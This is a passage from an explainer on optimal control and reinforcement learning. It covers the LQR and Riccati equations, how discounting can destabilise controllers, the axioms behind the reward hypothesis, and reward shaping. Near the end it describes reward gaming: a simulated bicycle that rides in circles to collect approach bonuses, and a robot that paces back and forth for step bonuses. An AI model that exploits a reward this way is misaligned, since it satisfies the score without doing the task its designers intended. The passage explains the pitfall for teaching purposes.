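For small δ, the last term is approximately C*(t,x) plus δ times the rate at which C* changes, partly because time passes and partly because the state moves. Subtracting C*(t,x) from both sides, dividing by δ and letting δ shrink to zero gives the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation:

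−∂C*/∂t = min over u of [L(x,u) + f(x,u) ∂C*/∂x], with C*(T,x) = Φ(x)

The best action balances the cost it incurs now against how fast it moves the system towards states with a lower cost-to-go. For example, suppose that dx/dt = u, the running cost is x² + u², and the task never ends. The cost-to-go then does not depend on t, so the left side is zero. If C*(x) = x², the bracket is x² + u² + 2xu = (x + u)². Its minimum is zero, as required, and occurs at u = −x. The optimal policy therefore moves the state towards zero at a speed equal to its distance from zero.

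Discounting at a rate β adds βC* to the left side. Random disturbances add a term on the right that depends on the curvature of the cost-to-go.

### The linear-quadratic regulator

Most control problems have no solution that anyone can write down. The best-known exception is the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, in which the next state is a linear function of the state and the action, and the stage cost is quadratic:

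qx² + ru²

Here x is an error, such as the gap between a room's temperature and the thermostat setting, and u is the size of the correction. The engineer chooses the weights q and r. (By custom r stands for the weight on effort. It is not a reward.)

Take the simplest system, x′ = x + u, with no discounting, and suppose that the cost-to-go has the form C*(x) = Px² for some number P. The Bellman equation becomes

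Px² = min over u of [qx² + ru² + P(x+u)²]

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −Px/(r+P). Putting this action back into the equation leaves a condition on P alone, the Riccati equation:

P = q + rP/(r+P)

With q = r = 1, this reduces to P² − P − 1 = 0, so P = 1.618 and u = −0.618x. The controller removes about 62% of the error at each step. With q = 1 and r = 10, the equation becomes P² − P − 10 = 0, so P = 3.70 and u = −0.27x. The table below compares the two controllers from a starting error of 10.

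| | r = 1 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Action | −0.618x | −0.27x |
| Steps until the error is below 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Sum of squared errors | 117 | 214 |
| Sum of squared efforts | 44.7 | 15.6 |

Which controller is better depends on the weights, which the designer sets according to how much effort an error is worth. With r = 10, one unit of effort adds as much to the control cost as an error of about 3.2, so the optimal controller corrects errors more slowly. Only the ratio of the two weights affects the optimal policy.

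Real systems have many state variables and several actions. The engineer then writes x′ = Ax + Bu and a stage cost of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where Q and R are matrices of weights. The solution keeps its form:

P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

u = −(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA x

A computer solves this quickly even for large systems.

Designers still have to use judgement to choose the weights. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, Recht (2018) observes that engineers are usually given the dynamics but are free to choose the cost function. They refine it repeatedly until the controller meets its specification, a process Recht describes as something of an art form. In one of his examples, a controller must push a unit mass to a target. The cost includes the position error and the force, and changing the weight on force changes how the controller trades speed against energy. Reward designers do the same kind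 of tuning when they adjust a penalty for jerky motion.

Recht argues that, because designers choose the cost, they should choose one that makes the problem easy to solve. Quadratic costs have an explicit solution, and random noise in the state raises the cost without changing the best action. If noise with variance σ² disturbs the state at each step, the term P(x+u)² in the Bellman equation grows by Pσ² on average, whatever the controller does.

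### Where practice differs

The calculation of P used the formula x′ = x + u. In many applications of reinforcement learning, the designer has no such formula. Recht therefore defines reinforcement learning as optimal control when the dynamics are unknown. Lee (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, writing that control traditionally begins with a mathematical model and an objective, while reinforcement learning begins with interaction and experience.

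Without a formula, an engineer can either fit a model to data and solve the control problem for that model, or let an algorithm learn directly from the rewards. Recht compared these approaches on the unit mass, in ten-step episodes. One episode of random pushes was enough to fit a model correct to three digits, and the resulting controller was almost optimal. Policy gradient, which adjusts the policy directly according to its returns, needed thousands of times as much data. Part of the reason is that the reward is a single number. Each step of a system with ten state variables provides ten equations for fitting a model, but only one for a method that learns values from rewards.

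This comparison favours models, because Recht fitted a linear model to a system that was linear. His second test shows how a fitted model can fail. Three heat sources in a data centre each warm by 1% per step if nothing cools them, and the cost puts a weight of 1,000 on cooling effort. A small error in the model can make a source appear to cool by itself, and the controller then cools it too little. Controllers designed from the fitted model alone often failed to keep the temperatures bounded. Controllers that allowed for errors in the model were much more reliable, while the methods without a model did far worse even with ten times as much data. These 2018 results come from small linear systems, so they are better evidence of the value of a good model than of what learning from rewards can achieve on harder tasks.

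Changing the reward can slow learning even if the ranking of policies stays the same. Recht notes that subtracting a million from rewards that lie between 0 and 1 slows a basic policy-search algorithm by a factor of a million. He had to subtract the average of earlier returns, among other adjustments, to get policy gradient to converge on the unit-mass problem.

A control cost also usually has a target. The LQR cost is never negative, and it is zero only when the error and the effort are both zero. As the state approaches the target, the costs shrink so fast that their undiscounted sum is finite. With q = r = 1 and a starting error of 10, the total is 161.8. A reward for running as fast as possible has no such target, and the robot can go on earning it forever, so the designer needs a deadline, an average or a discount factor. Changing the reward into a cost that penalises falling short of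 a chosen top speed does not avoid this, because the total would still grow without limit unless the robot kept getting closer to that speed. Continual noise also makes a regulator's total cost grow without limit, so Buchli and colleagues discount the infinite-horizon problem in that case.

Reinforcement learning places far fewer restrictions on the score than a quadratic cost does. A reward can be the number of rows cleared in Tetris or the result of a program's check of a mathematical proof, neither of which has a useful derivative. A quadratic cost makes an error of 10 a hundred times as bad as an error of 1. It also treats a tank that is 10 litres too full like one that is 10 litres too empty, even if only the overfull tank floods the building. Engineers often handle such cases with a hard limit separate from the cost.

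### Proofs of stability

Control engineers usually care more about stability than about a low cost. A controlled system is stable if a state that starts near the target stays near it, and asymptotically stable if it also converges to the target. Engineers typically prove stability with a Lyapunov function, U, which must be zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never increase along a trajectory. If U strictly decreases everywhere except at the target, the state converges.

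Finding a Lyapunov function is usually hard work. Vernade and colleagues say that much of the adaptive control literature, thousands of papers over three decades, has concentrated on constructing them. The LQR provides one for free. Without discounting or noise, the Bellman equation under the optimal policy rearranges to

C*(x′) − C*(x) = −(qx² + ru²)

so the cost-to-go falls at every step by exactly the stage cost. In the example with q = r = 1, a controller that starts from an error of 10 has a cost-to-go of 161.8, and one step later it has 23.6. The difference of 138.2 is the cost of that step, 100 for the error and 38.2 for the effort. The optimal cost-to-go is therefore also a proof of stability.

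Such a proof covers every starting state, including untested ones, whereas a measured return covers only the trajectories the agent happened to follow. Vernade and colleagues describe this as a difference of research culture. Control researchers expect a mathematical certificate, while reinforcement learning researchers expect good scores on standard benchmarks. The difference reflects the settings in which each field developed, since a learning agent in a simulator can fail a million times with little harm, but an aircraft controller cannot.

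A certificate also has limits, because it applies only to the model, not to the machine. Vernade and colleagues cite John Doyle's 1978 paper on regulators as the best-known example of designs that are optimal in theory but not robustly stable. They also note that the usual reinforcement learning objective doesn't include stability or safety. The designer has to add these requirements to the cost function, and the agent may still violate them while learning.

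### How discounting can cost stability

The proof above depended on having no discount. The system x′ = 2x + u, with q = r = 1, doubles its error at every step unless the controller acts. Without discounting, the Riccati equation gives P = 4.236. The optimal action is u = −1.618x, which multiplies the state by 0.382 at each step.

With a discount factor, the condition for this system becomes

P = 1 + 4γP/(1+γP)

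and the optimal policy multiplies the state by 2/(1+γP) at each step. For γ = 0.2, P is √5, or 2.236, and the multiplier is 1.382. The optimal controller lets the error grow by 38% per step, so after ten steps it is about 25 times as large as at the start. The following table gives the total cost of four controllers from a starting error of 1.

| Action | Error after each step | Total cost, undiscounted | Total cost with γ = 0.2 |
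|---|---|---|---|
| −1.618x | shrinks to 0.382 of its size | 4.24 | 3.73 |
| −1.1x | shrinks to 0.9 of its size | 11.63 | 2.64 |
| −0.618x | grows by a factor of 1.382 | infinite | 2.24 |
| none | doubles | infinite | 5.00 |

The squared error grows by a factor of 1.91 per step under the discounted optimum, but the discount factor of 0.2 makes each discounted cost only 0.38 times the one before. Discounting this heavily would be sensible if the process had an 80% chance of ending after each step. If γ is only a setting that makes training easier, the designer has asked for a controller that lets the error grow without limit. An engineer who compared only the discounted returns would also pick the unstable controller, because its return of −2.24 is the highest of the four.

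For this system, the optimal policy is stable only when γ is above 1/3. There is a threshold because, in the discounted Bellman equation, C*(x) equals the stage cost plus γC*(x′), so the cost-to-go falls from one step to the next only if the stage cost is more than (1−γ)C*(x). With γ = 1, any positive stage cost is enough. With γ = 0.2 and an error of 1, the stage cost would have to exceed 1.79, but under the optimal policy it is only 1.38, so the cost-to-go rises and no longer works as a Lyapunov function.

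de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, give a stranger example with two state variables. Left alone, the system settles by itself, and it also settles under the optimal controller when γ is below 0.02, because such a short-sighted controller hardly acts. For γ between 0.02 and 0.12 the optimal controller makes the system unstable, and above 0.12 it is stable again. Discounting can thus lead an optimal controller to destabilise a system that was safe without it.

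When the dynamics are linear and known, the engineer can check stability from the closed-loop system. A learner that has only an estimate of the cost-to-go needs a test based on that estimate, and such tests can be far too cautious. In the two-variable example, a test from the earlier literature confirms stability only when γ is at least 0.97. A new test by de Brusse and colleagues confirms it down to 0.30, and an exact test, which adds another quadratic term to the cost-to-go, gives the true boundary of 0.12.

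The usual remedy is to raise γ step by step, since a γ close enough to 1 guarantees stability for this class of problems. When the designer has a reason to keep γ low, such as learning from limited data, De Brusse and colleagues look for a stabilising controller whose discounted cost is close to the optimum. In the table above, u = −1.1x is such a controller. Its discounted cost is 18% above the optimum, and it brings the error to zero.

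Solving the Bellman equation does not guarantee the right policy. Without discounting, the condition on P for x′ = 2x + u has a second solution, P = −0.236, which corresponds to a policy that multiplies the error by 2.618 at each step. This P cannot be the true cost-to-go, because costs are never negative. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) proves for the continuous-time, discounted LQR that at most one solution of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation gives a stable system, and that a stable solution exists only if the discount is not too steep. An algorithm that only reduces its error in the equation could therefore settle on the wrong solution.

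Control theorists who study stabilisation mostly avoid the problem. *Infinite Horizon Optimal Control Problems with Discount Factors* (2026) notes that stabilisation problems involve no discounted cost. It also gives the state and the control separate discount factors, and finds that discounting the control can make the state grow without bound. For noisy systems under a discounted cost, *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) proves a weaker property called recurrence, in which the state keeps returning to a region around the target. The designer obtains recurrence by adjusting the discount factor.

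### Running fast and tracking a reference

Vernade and colleagues compare the two traditions on the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints that is a common benchmark. In reinforcement learning, the reward encourages the robot to run as fast as possible but doesn't specify how it should move its legs. In the control version, each joint has to follow a reference, which is a prescribed sequence of angles, and the cost is the gap between the actual and prescribed angles. This tracking cost is useful only if the designer already knows a good gait.

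They first trained a policy with soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, using speed as the reward. It learned to run in about 200,000 steps, and they trained it for a million. They then stopped the learning and let the robot run for another 200,000 steps before halving the damping in all six joints, as might happen after someone oils them. The policy's performance dropped sharply because it kept applying torques suited to stiffer joints.

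But the right gait had hardly changed. Vernade and colleagues therefore trained a policy that chooses desired joint angles instead of torques, and added a simple controller that computes the torques needed to reach those angles. With fixed settings, this combination ran as well as the original policy before the change and only slightly better than it afterwards. They then made the controller adaptive. They fitted a linear model of how each joint usually responds, using 200,000 steps of normal running, and the controller adjusted itself during the run to keep each joint's response close to that model. The robot then ran well after the change, although the policy had learned nothing new.

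In the experiment, the reward for speed selects a gait, and the tracking objective keeps the joints on it when the robot changes. But the proof of stability that makes adaptive control attractive does not carry over. The robot's feet hit the ground in ways that no linear model can reproduce, so Vernade and colleagues had to reset the reference model to the robot's actual state at every step, which breaks the assumptions behind the proof. They also point out that one could instead continue training the policy after the change, but they did not test this.

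## Which goals can a sum of rewards express?

Reward functions and control costs both express a goal as a sum of one number per step. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, proposed in 2004, holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives. If he is right, a designer who cannot find a suitable reward function should keep looking; otherwise, some goals need another format, and it would help to know which.

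Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward is enough* for a similarly named but different claim, that intelligence can arise from maximising reward. A squirrel that only needs to keep its hunger down still has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead would-be thieves. Their claim is about the abilities an agent develops in pursuing a goal, whereas the reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can represent, so either could be true without the other.

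In one sense the reward hypothesis is trivially true. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that a designer who wants one particular policy, with a fixed action for each state, can give a reward of +1 for each action that follows it and −1 for each that departs from it. But the designer must already know the policy, and the reward does little to rank the others. A delivery robot that departs from the policy once by entering a flower bed loses as much reward as one that departs once by driving down a staircase. The harder question is whether rewards can rank behaviour as the designer would.

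### Three ways to define a task

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* distinguishes having a task in mind from expressing it. Alice, a designer, decides what she wants and then writes a reward function for Bob, a learning agent. Her task can take three forms.

She may name a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses this task if every acceptable policy is optimal and every other policy has a lower expected return. She may instead rank policies, for instance as great, good and unacceptable, and then the reward function must give them expected returns in the same order. Or she may rank trajectories of a fixed length by how well they turned out, and then their returns must be in the same order. For example, she may want Bob to reach the goal safely in under 30 steps or, failing that, to reach a halfway point in under 20.

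*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats the reward function as syntax and the preference order as its meaning. Doubling all the delivery robot's rewards changes the syntax but not the meaning. In these terms, the 2021 paper proves that each of the three forms includes tasks whose meaning no Markov reward can express. One such task is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is, when the state records only the agent's position.

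An even smaller case shows why. Suppose the delivery robot alternates forever between two floors, whatever it does, and on each floor it can use the front corridor (F) or the back corridor (B). The office staff want it to use the front corridor on one floor and the back corridor on the other, and do not mind which floor gets which. Of the four policies FF, FB, BF and BB, only FB and BF are acceptable.

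Suppose some reward function makes both of them optimal. The front corridor must then be a best action on the first floor because FB is optimal, and the back corridor must be one too because BF is optimal. The same holds on the second floor. The robot can combine best actions freely, so FF and BB are also optimal, and the reward expresses no preference among the four policies.

Letting the two acceptable policies have different returns does not help. The choice of corridor never affects where the robot goes next, so each policy's return is a first-floor part plus a second-floor part, and

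J(FB) + J(BF) = J(FF) + J(BB)

because each side contains the same four parts. If both acceptable policies beat both of the others, the left side would be larger.

This extra freedom does help with a less demanding task, in which only BB is unacceptable. Any reward function that makes the other three policies equally good makes BB equally good too. But if Alice only requires each of the three to beat BB, she can give a reward of 1 for the front corridor and 0 for the back.

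The paper also gives an algorithm that decides whether a given task has a Markov reward in a given environment. It relies on the fact that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards:

J(π) = Σ (expected discounted number of times π takes action a in state s) × R(s,a)

The weights depend only on the policy and the environment, so a computer can calculate them before anyone chooses the rewards. Each requirement that one policy beat another is then a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Given a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm compares them with the policies that differ from one of them in a single action, and searches for the rewards that give the widest margin. Those rewards express the task if the margin is positive; otherwise, no Markov reward does. For the two floors, the best margin is zero. The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the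 problem if rewards can take any value. Restricting them to a finite list of values makes the problem NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

In tests on small random environments, mostly with four states and three actions, there were almost always some randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies that a sum of rewards could not express. The proportion of such sets rose as the policies within them became less alike. These failures therefore also occur outside contrived examples, although random sets of policies are weak evidence of how often a designer will meet one.

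The algorithm is also hard to use. Alice has to know the transition probabilities and the acceptable policies, and if she knows both, the agent has little left to learn. She also can't assume that the algorithm's answer for one building applies to another, since a task may have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single reward function that works in both.

### From preferences to rewards

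In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) avoid this difficulty by starting from preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, instead of preferences over policies. Since outcomes are often uncertain, the designer compares lotteries, which assign probabilities to histories. The goal is defined without reference to the environment, which only limits the lotteries that an agent can bring about.

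The argument uses four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in their book on game theory in the 1940s.

| Axiom | What it requires of the designer |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any lotteries A and B, the designer prefers one of them or is indifferent. |
| Transitivity | A designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. |
| Independence | A designer who prefers A to B still does so when a coin may replace either of them with the same C. |
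| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. |

Suppose the office prefers a prompt delivery to a late one, and a late one to a lost parcel. Continuity requires some probability of loss at which the office is indifferent between accepting a late delivery and taking a gamble that ends in either a prompt delivery or a lost parcel. Designers can also use such break-even points to test a finished reward function.

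Preferences that satisfy the four axioms have a utility function, u, such that the designer always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This utility belongs to a whole history. To turn it into rewards, one can pay the agent at each step for the change in utility that the step brings about:

r(step, history so far) = u(history with the step added) − u(history so far)

If the empty history has a utility of zero, these changes add up to the utility of the finished history. Every goal that satisfies the four axioms therefore has a reward function, but the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Suppose the utility is 10 if the robot gets a parcel signed and then delivers it, and zero otherwise. The robot then receives a reward of 10 for delivering the parcel only if it got the signature first.

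A Markov reward cannot make that distinction unless the latest step itself records the signature. Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Take two histories, A and B, and put the same step t in front of each, which gives t·A and t·B. Under the axiom, the preference between the extended histories must be γ(t) times as strong as the preference between the original ones:

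u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

The factor γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on the step t but not on A or B. Bowling and colleagues state the axiom without utilities, as indifference between two lotteries. One gives t·A with probability 1/(1+γ(t)) and B otherwise, and the other gives t·B with probability 1/(1+γ(t)) and A otherwise. When γ(t) is 1, both lotteries are fair coin tosses. If a coin then decides between a good delivery and a poor one, and the robot must wait for the lift before one of them, the designer does not care which delivery has the wait.

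A Markov reward follows in two lines. Rearranging the equation gives

u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) = u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B)

so this quantity is the same for every continuation and depends only on t. Call it r(t). Then

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

This is the recursion of the return, with a discount that may vary from step to step. Pitis derived the same form from other axioms. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, so a goal has a Markov reward in this sense exactly when it satisfies all five axioms. The preferences determine the discount uniquely and the rewards up to a positive multiple.

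The office with two floors breaks the fifth axiom. The preferred corridor on the second floor is the back one if the agent took the front corridor on the first floor, and the front one if it took the back. The earlier step therefore reverses the preference. Multiplying a preference by γ(t), which is never negative, can weaken or remove it but can't reverse it.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached related results a year earlier for trajectories in a known Markov process. They added one of three increasingly strict conditions to the four axioms.

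| Added condition | Meaning | Utility of a trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | The past does not change the ranking of possible futures. | Reward of the first step, plus a positive multiple of the utility of the rest |
| Additivity | The past does not change the strength of those preferences either. | Plain sum of rewards |
| Path-obliviousness | Only the starting and final states matter. | Potential of the final state minus potential of the starting state |

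A potential is a number attached to a state. Chess is path-oblivious because only the result counts, but gymnastics is not, because judges score the whole routine. A quiz with a round that doubles all later prizes satisfies memorylessness, because the doubling never changes which later prize is better, but it violates additivity, because the doubling changes how much is at stake. Bowling and colleagues show that their fifth axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) may exceed 1, and to additivity if γ(t) is always 1.

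### Goals that need memory

The task of getting a signature and then delivering the parcel satisfies the first four axioms but not the fifth. Arriving at the door is worth 10 more than wandering about if the agent has the signature, but no more if it doesn't. The task fails the fifth axiom because 10 is not a multiple of zero.

Designers usually fix this by adding the relevant part of the past to the state. If the state records whether the robot has the signature, a reward of 10 for arriving with it and zero otherwise depends only on the latest step. The same fix works for the two floors. If the state includes the corridor that the robot used last, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the robot switches corridors.

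A reward machine represents this kind of memory as a small diagram of nodes joined by arrows. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018, and *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* lists them among notions of task that are often more general than the ones it studies. Events in the environment move the machine along the arrows, and each move has a reward. The delivery task needs three nodes, for "unsigned", "signed" and "delivered". Getting the signature moves the machine from the first node to the second with a reward of 0, and reaching the door then moves it to the third with a reward of 10. Reaching the door without a signature leaves the machine at the first node and gives no reward.

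If the agent can observe the current node as well as its own position, the reward is Markov again. A building with 500 squares then has 1,000 states before delivery, since the agent can be on each square with or without a signature. Recording the whole history would require far more states, because four possible actions give more than a trillion action sequences of length 20. Designers can also write such tasks as formulas of temporal logic, which has symbols for "eventually", "always" and "until".

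Adding memory fixes only violations of the fifth axiom. If a goal violates any of the first four, no utility function can represent the designer's preferences, even over complete histories, so recording more of the past cannot help.

### Incomparable values and aversion to risk

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) say they think the field should examine three assumptions more critically, including the reward hypothesis. They question completeness in particular, citing the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that may have no common measure. Possible examples are happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and a breakfast.

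Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. An office that is indifferent between a fast delivery and a quiet one would choose the fast one if it became a second faster. An office that cannot compare speed with quiet would still be undecided. A reward function cannot represent the second office's preferences, because returns are numbers, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The designer therefore has to settle the comparison when writing the reward function, even if the office never has.

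Risk aversion is harder to classify because the term covers several kinds of goal. Silver and colleagues say that a single reward can represent risk-averse utilities, which is correct for one kind. Suppose the office values a day's total score at its square root. It then prefers a guaranteed 9, worth 3, to a coin toss between 0 and 25, worth 2.5 on average, even though the coin toss has the higher expected score. These preferences satisfy the four axioms. The designer can set each reward to the increase in the square root of the running total, as long as the state includes that total.

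A penalty on variance is different because it can make the best policy depend on earlier rewards. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a further reward of 0 or 1. Its score is the mean return minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives a return of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so the score is 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a return of 1, with no variance, so the score is 1. The best policy therefore has to remember the first reward.

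Bowling and colleagues attribute this to a failure of the fifth axiom and fix it by adding the first reward to the state. The designer can then reward the best policy. But the variance penalty also violates independence. A certain return of 1 scores 1 and a certain return of 2 scores 2, yet a coin toss between them scores 0.75, less than either. Independence requires the coin toss to rank above a certain 1, since it replaces half the chance of a 1 with a chance of a 2. So no expected sum of rewards can rank every policy as the variance penalty does, however much the agent remembers.

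Abel and colleagues also cite the Allais paradox, in which many people prefer a guaranteed prize to a gamble on a larger one, but reverse their choice once both prizes become unlikely. Bowling and colleagues do not think this behaviour refutes the reward hypothesis, because people may state a goal rationally and still pursue it badly. This defence works if the reversal is a mistake, but it is weaker if people stand by their choices after someone has explained the axiom to them.

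### Hard limits

Suppose the office will not accept any extra risk of a collision in exchange for speed. The usual approach is to subtract a large penalty, K, from the return after a collision. The short route has a return of 8 and the long route 6. If the short route has a collision probability of 0.001 and the long route has none, the robot takes the long route only if

8 − 0.001K < 6

so K must be more than 2,000. In a quieter building, where the short route's collision probability is 0.0001, K must be more than 20,000. A large enough penalty exists for each building, but for any fixed K there is a risk small enough for the robot to accept.

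Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state the office's demand as an axiom they call Safety First: any lottery with some chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than any lottery without it. This breaks continuity, because a late delivery is worse than a prompt one and better than a collision, yet no lottery between a prompt delivery and a collision is exactly as good as the late delivery.

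Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s that without continuity, utility becomes a list of numbers. The lists follow lexicographic order, like words in a dictionary, with each later entry used only to break a tie in the earlier ones. Safety First needs only two entries. The first is the negative of the probability of an unsafe outcome, and the second is the ordinary expected return, to which unsafe outcomes contribute nothing. The short route scores (−0.001, 7.992) and the long route (0, 6), so the long route ranks higher, as it does in any building where its risk is lower.

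Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, with enough discounting, such problems resemble ordinary ones in having a policy that is optimal from every starting state and needs neither memory nor random choices. They offer no new method for finding this policy, and they accept that goals with such strict priorities may be rare. A strict priority can also stop a robot from doing its job. If every route carries some risk of a collision and the charging dock carries none, a robot that puts safety first in this sense will never leave the dock.

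Many real limits allow some risk. Suppose collisions are acceptable on at most 1% of trips. The short route has an average return of 8 with collisions on 2% of trips, and the long route has a return of 6 with none. The robot does best by tossing a fair coin before each trip to choose the route, which gives an average return of 7 with collisions on 1% of trips. This is a constrained problem, in which the agent maximises one expected sum while keeping another within a limit.

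No single reward can make the coin toss the only best policy. A penalty of 100 per collision lowers the short route's score to 8 − 0.02 × 100 = 6, the same as the long route's. Every mixture of the two routes is then optimal, including always taking the short route, which breaks the limit. If the penalty is smaller, the robot always takes the short route, and if it is larger, the robot always takes the long one.

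The office's preferences break independence. It would rather use the long route for all deliveries than the short route for all of them. But if half the deliveries already go by the long route, it prefers the short route for the other half. Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained problems do not always fit their notion of a goal. But businesses and regulators often set limits on averages, so it seems more natural to call these reasonable goals that one reward cannot express. An engineer can still handle them by keeping the two rewards separate and using an algorithm for constrained problems.

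### One number or several?

Silver and colleagues argue that a single reward can combine several objectives by weighting them. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that agents should receive a vector of rewards, one for each objective. They say that linear weights cannot reach some good compromises, that no single number can represent a lexicographic order, and that a vector makes it easier to adapt when goals change.

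A weighted sum of scores can rule out a balanced option whatever the weights. Suppose three routes have scores for speed and quiet of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). With a weight w on speed and 1−w on quiet, the first two routes total 10w and 10(1−w), and the balanced route totals 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so the balanced route never has the highest total.

But this objection applies to linear weights, not to single rewards in general. If the office judges each delivery by the lower of its two scores, the balanced route is worth 4 and the others are worth 0. This utility satisfies the four axioms, so a designer can express it with one reward if the state records both running scores. The argument from lexicographic order is stronger, because lexicographic preferences violate continuity however much the state records.

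Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. They infer that no single signal could combine pain and hunger, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) agrees that a single reward cannot express some biological goals, but attributes this to needs that set a minimum, such as having enough food on average. Like the office's limit on collisions, these needs break independence. Having many drives does not by itself cause the problem, since a fixed function can combine them and the state can include weights that change with circumstances.

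The argument about changing goals holds even when a single reward expresses each goal perfectly. A robot whose only feedback is speed minus noise cannot tell whether a score of −3 means it was slow or loud. If the office next door becomes a hospital ward and quiet matters twice as much, the robot has to learn again from new rewards. A robot that has learned about speed and noise separately can reuse what it knows.

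Bowling and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Miura that vector (multidimensional) Markov rewards are strictly more expressive than scalar ones, and add that each of the extra goals breaks at least one of the five axioms. With a vector reward, the designer must also choose a rule for deciding between a faster policy and a quieter one. That rule may be a weighting, a priority or a limit.

*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) goes further and argues for eliminating the reward function. It calls the reward hypothesis a barrier to progress on tasks as large as the video game *Zelda*, where nobody knows how to break the Bellman equation for a sparse reward into manageable parts. This is an objection to planning with rewards, so it would stand even if a sum of rewards could express every goal. Abel and colleagues would instead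 keep reward as one language for goals and use others, such as constraints and logical formulas, where the five axioms do not fit.

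## Can extra rewards speed learning without changing the goal?

A reward function can express a goal exactly and still give an agent almost nothing to learn from. Suppose a task takes n correct actions in a row, the agent chooses among k actions at each step, and it earns +1 for finishing and zero before that. Until the agent has finished once, it has no reason to prefer one action to another, so it acts at random. Its chance of success in a single attempt is

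(1/k)^n

With four actions and 10 steps, the chance is about one in a million, and with 20 steps it is about one in a trillion. A computer a thousand times faster would let the agent reach only five steps further.

The estimate assumes that one mistake ruins the attempt. In a corridor 20 steps long, where a wrong action moves the robot back one square (or into the wall behind its starting square), a robot that chooses randomly between the two directions reaches the far end after 420 steps on average. On a keypad with two keys and a 20-press code, where one wrong press clears the whole entry, random pressing takes about 2.1 million presses on average.

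A sparse signal is enough if the agent receives it early. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes an agent that learned to balance a simulated bicycle when its only feedback was a penalty for falling over. The agent fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds. In one run, none of the first 151 rides went further than seven metres, but each ended in a fall, so the agent received a penalty it could learn from. It would have learned nothing from those rides if its only feedback had been a reward for reaching a house half a kilometre away.

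### What to achieve and how to achieve it

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto advise designers to use reward to specify what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. They would reward a chess program only for winning. If it also earned reward for taking pieces, it might find a way to take them even if that meant losing the game. A designer who knows something useful about how to play should put it in the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates.

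Another argument for the rule is that the designer may be wrong about how to do the task. Randløv points out that a designer who rewards only results needs to know which states are good or bad, but not which actions are right. Her example is Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which played more than a million games against itself and had come close to expert strength by 1995. It handled one opening position differently from the experts, and analysis showed that its strategy was better, so a bonus for following expert practice would have taught it the weaker move.

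Designers break the rule mostly to save time. They often know which way the agent should go, and on a real machine every failed attempt takes time and may cause damage. Some trainers of language models similarly reward each step of a solution as well as the final answer. Sutton and Barto's alternative is also awkward when a neural network estimates the values, because the designer cannot directly set a starting value for each state.

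### Paying the agent to go in circles

Suppose the delivery robot's designer keeps the original rewards but adds a bonus of 3 for every step towards the door, with no extra penalty for steps away from it. Without discounting, the three-step route now earns 2 + 2 + 13 = 17. But a robot that keeps stepping forward and back earns 2 − 1 = 1 for each pair of steps, so it can collect 50 in an episode of 100 steps without delivering anything.

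A bonus of 1 would have been harmless here, because each pair of steps would then have a net reward of −1. The largest safe bonus depends on the step penalty and on every loop the agent could travel. A designer can check all the loops in a corridor, but this is hard to do in an environment as large as a city.

The best-known real case continues the bicycle work. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted the agent to ride to a particular place as well as balance. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to their account as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

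Riding in circles earned the bicycle points because it got a bonus for approaching the goal but no penalty for moving away. If the bonus is one point per metre and the goal is far away, a circle with a radius of 30 metres earns about 60 points per lap, since the bicycle gets 60 metres closer on one half of the circle and loses the same distance on the other.

### Potential-based shaping

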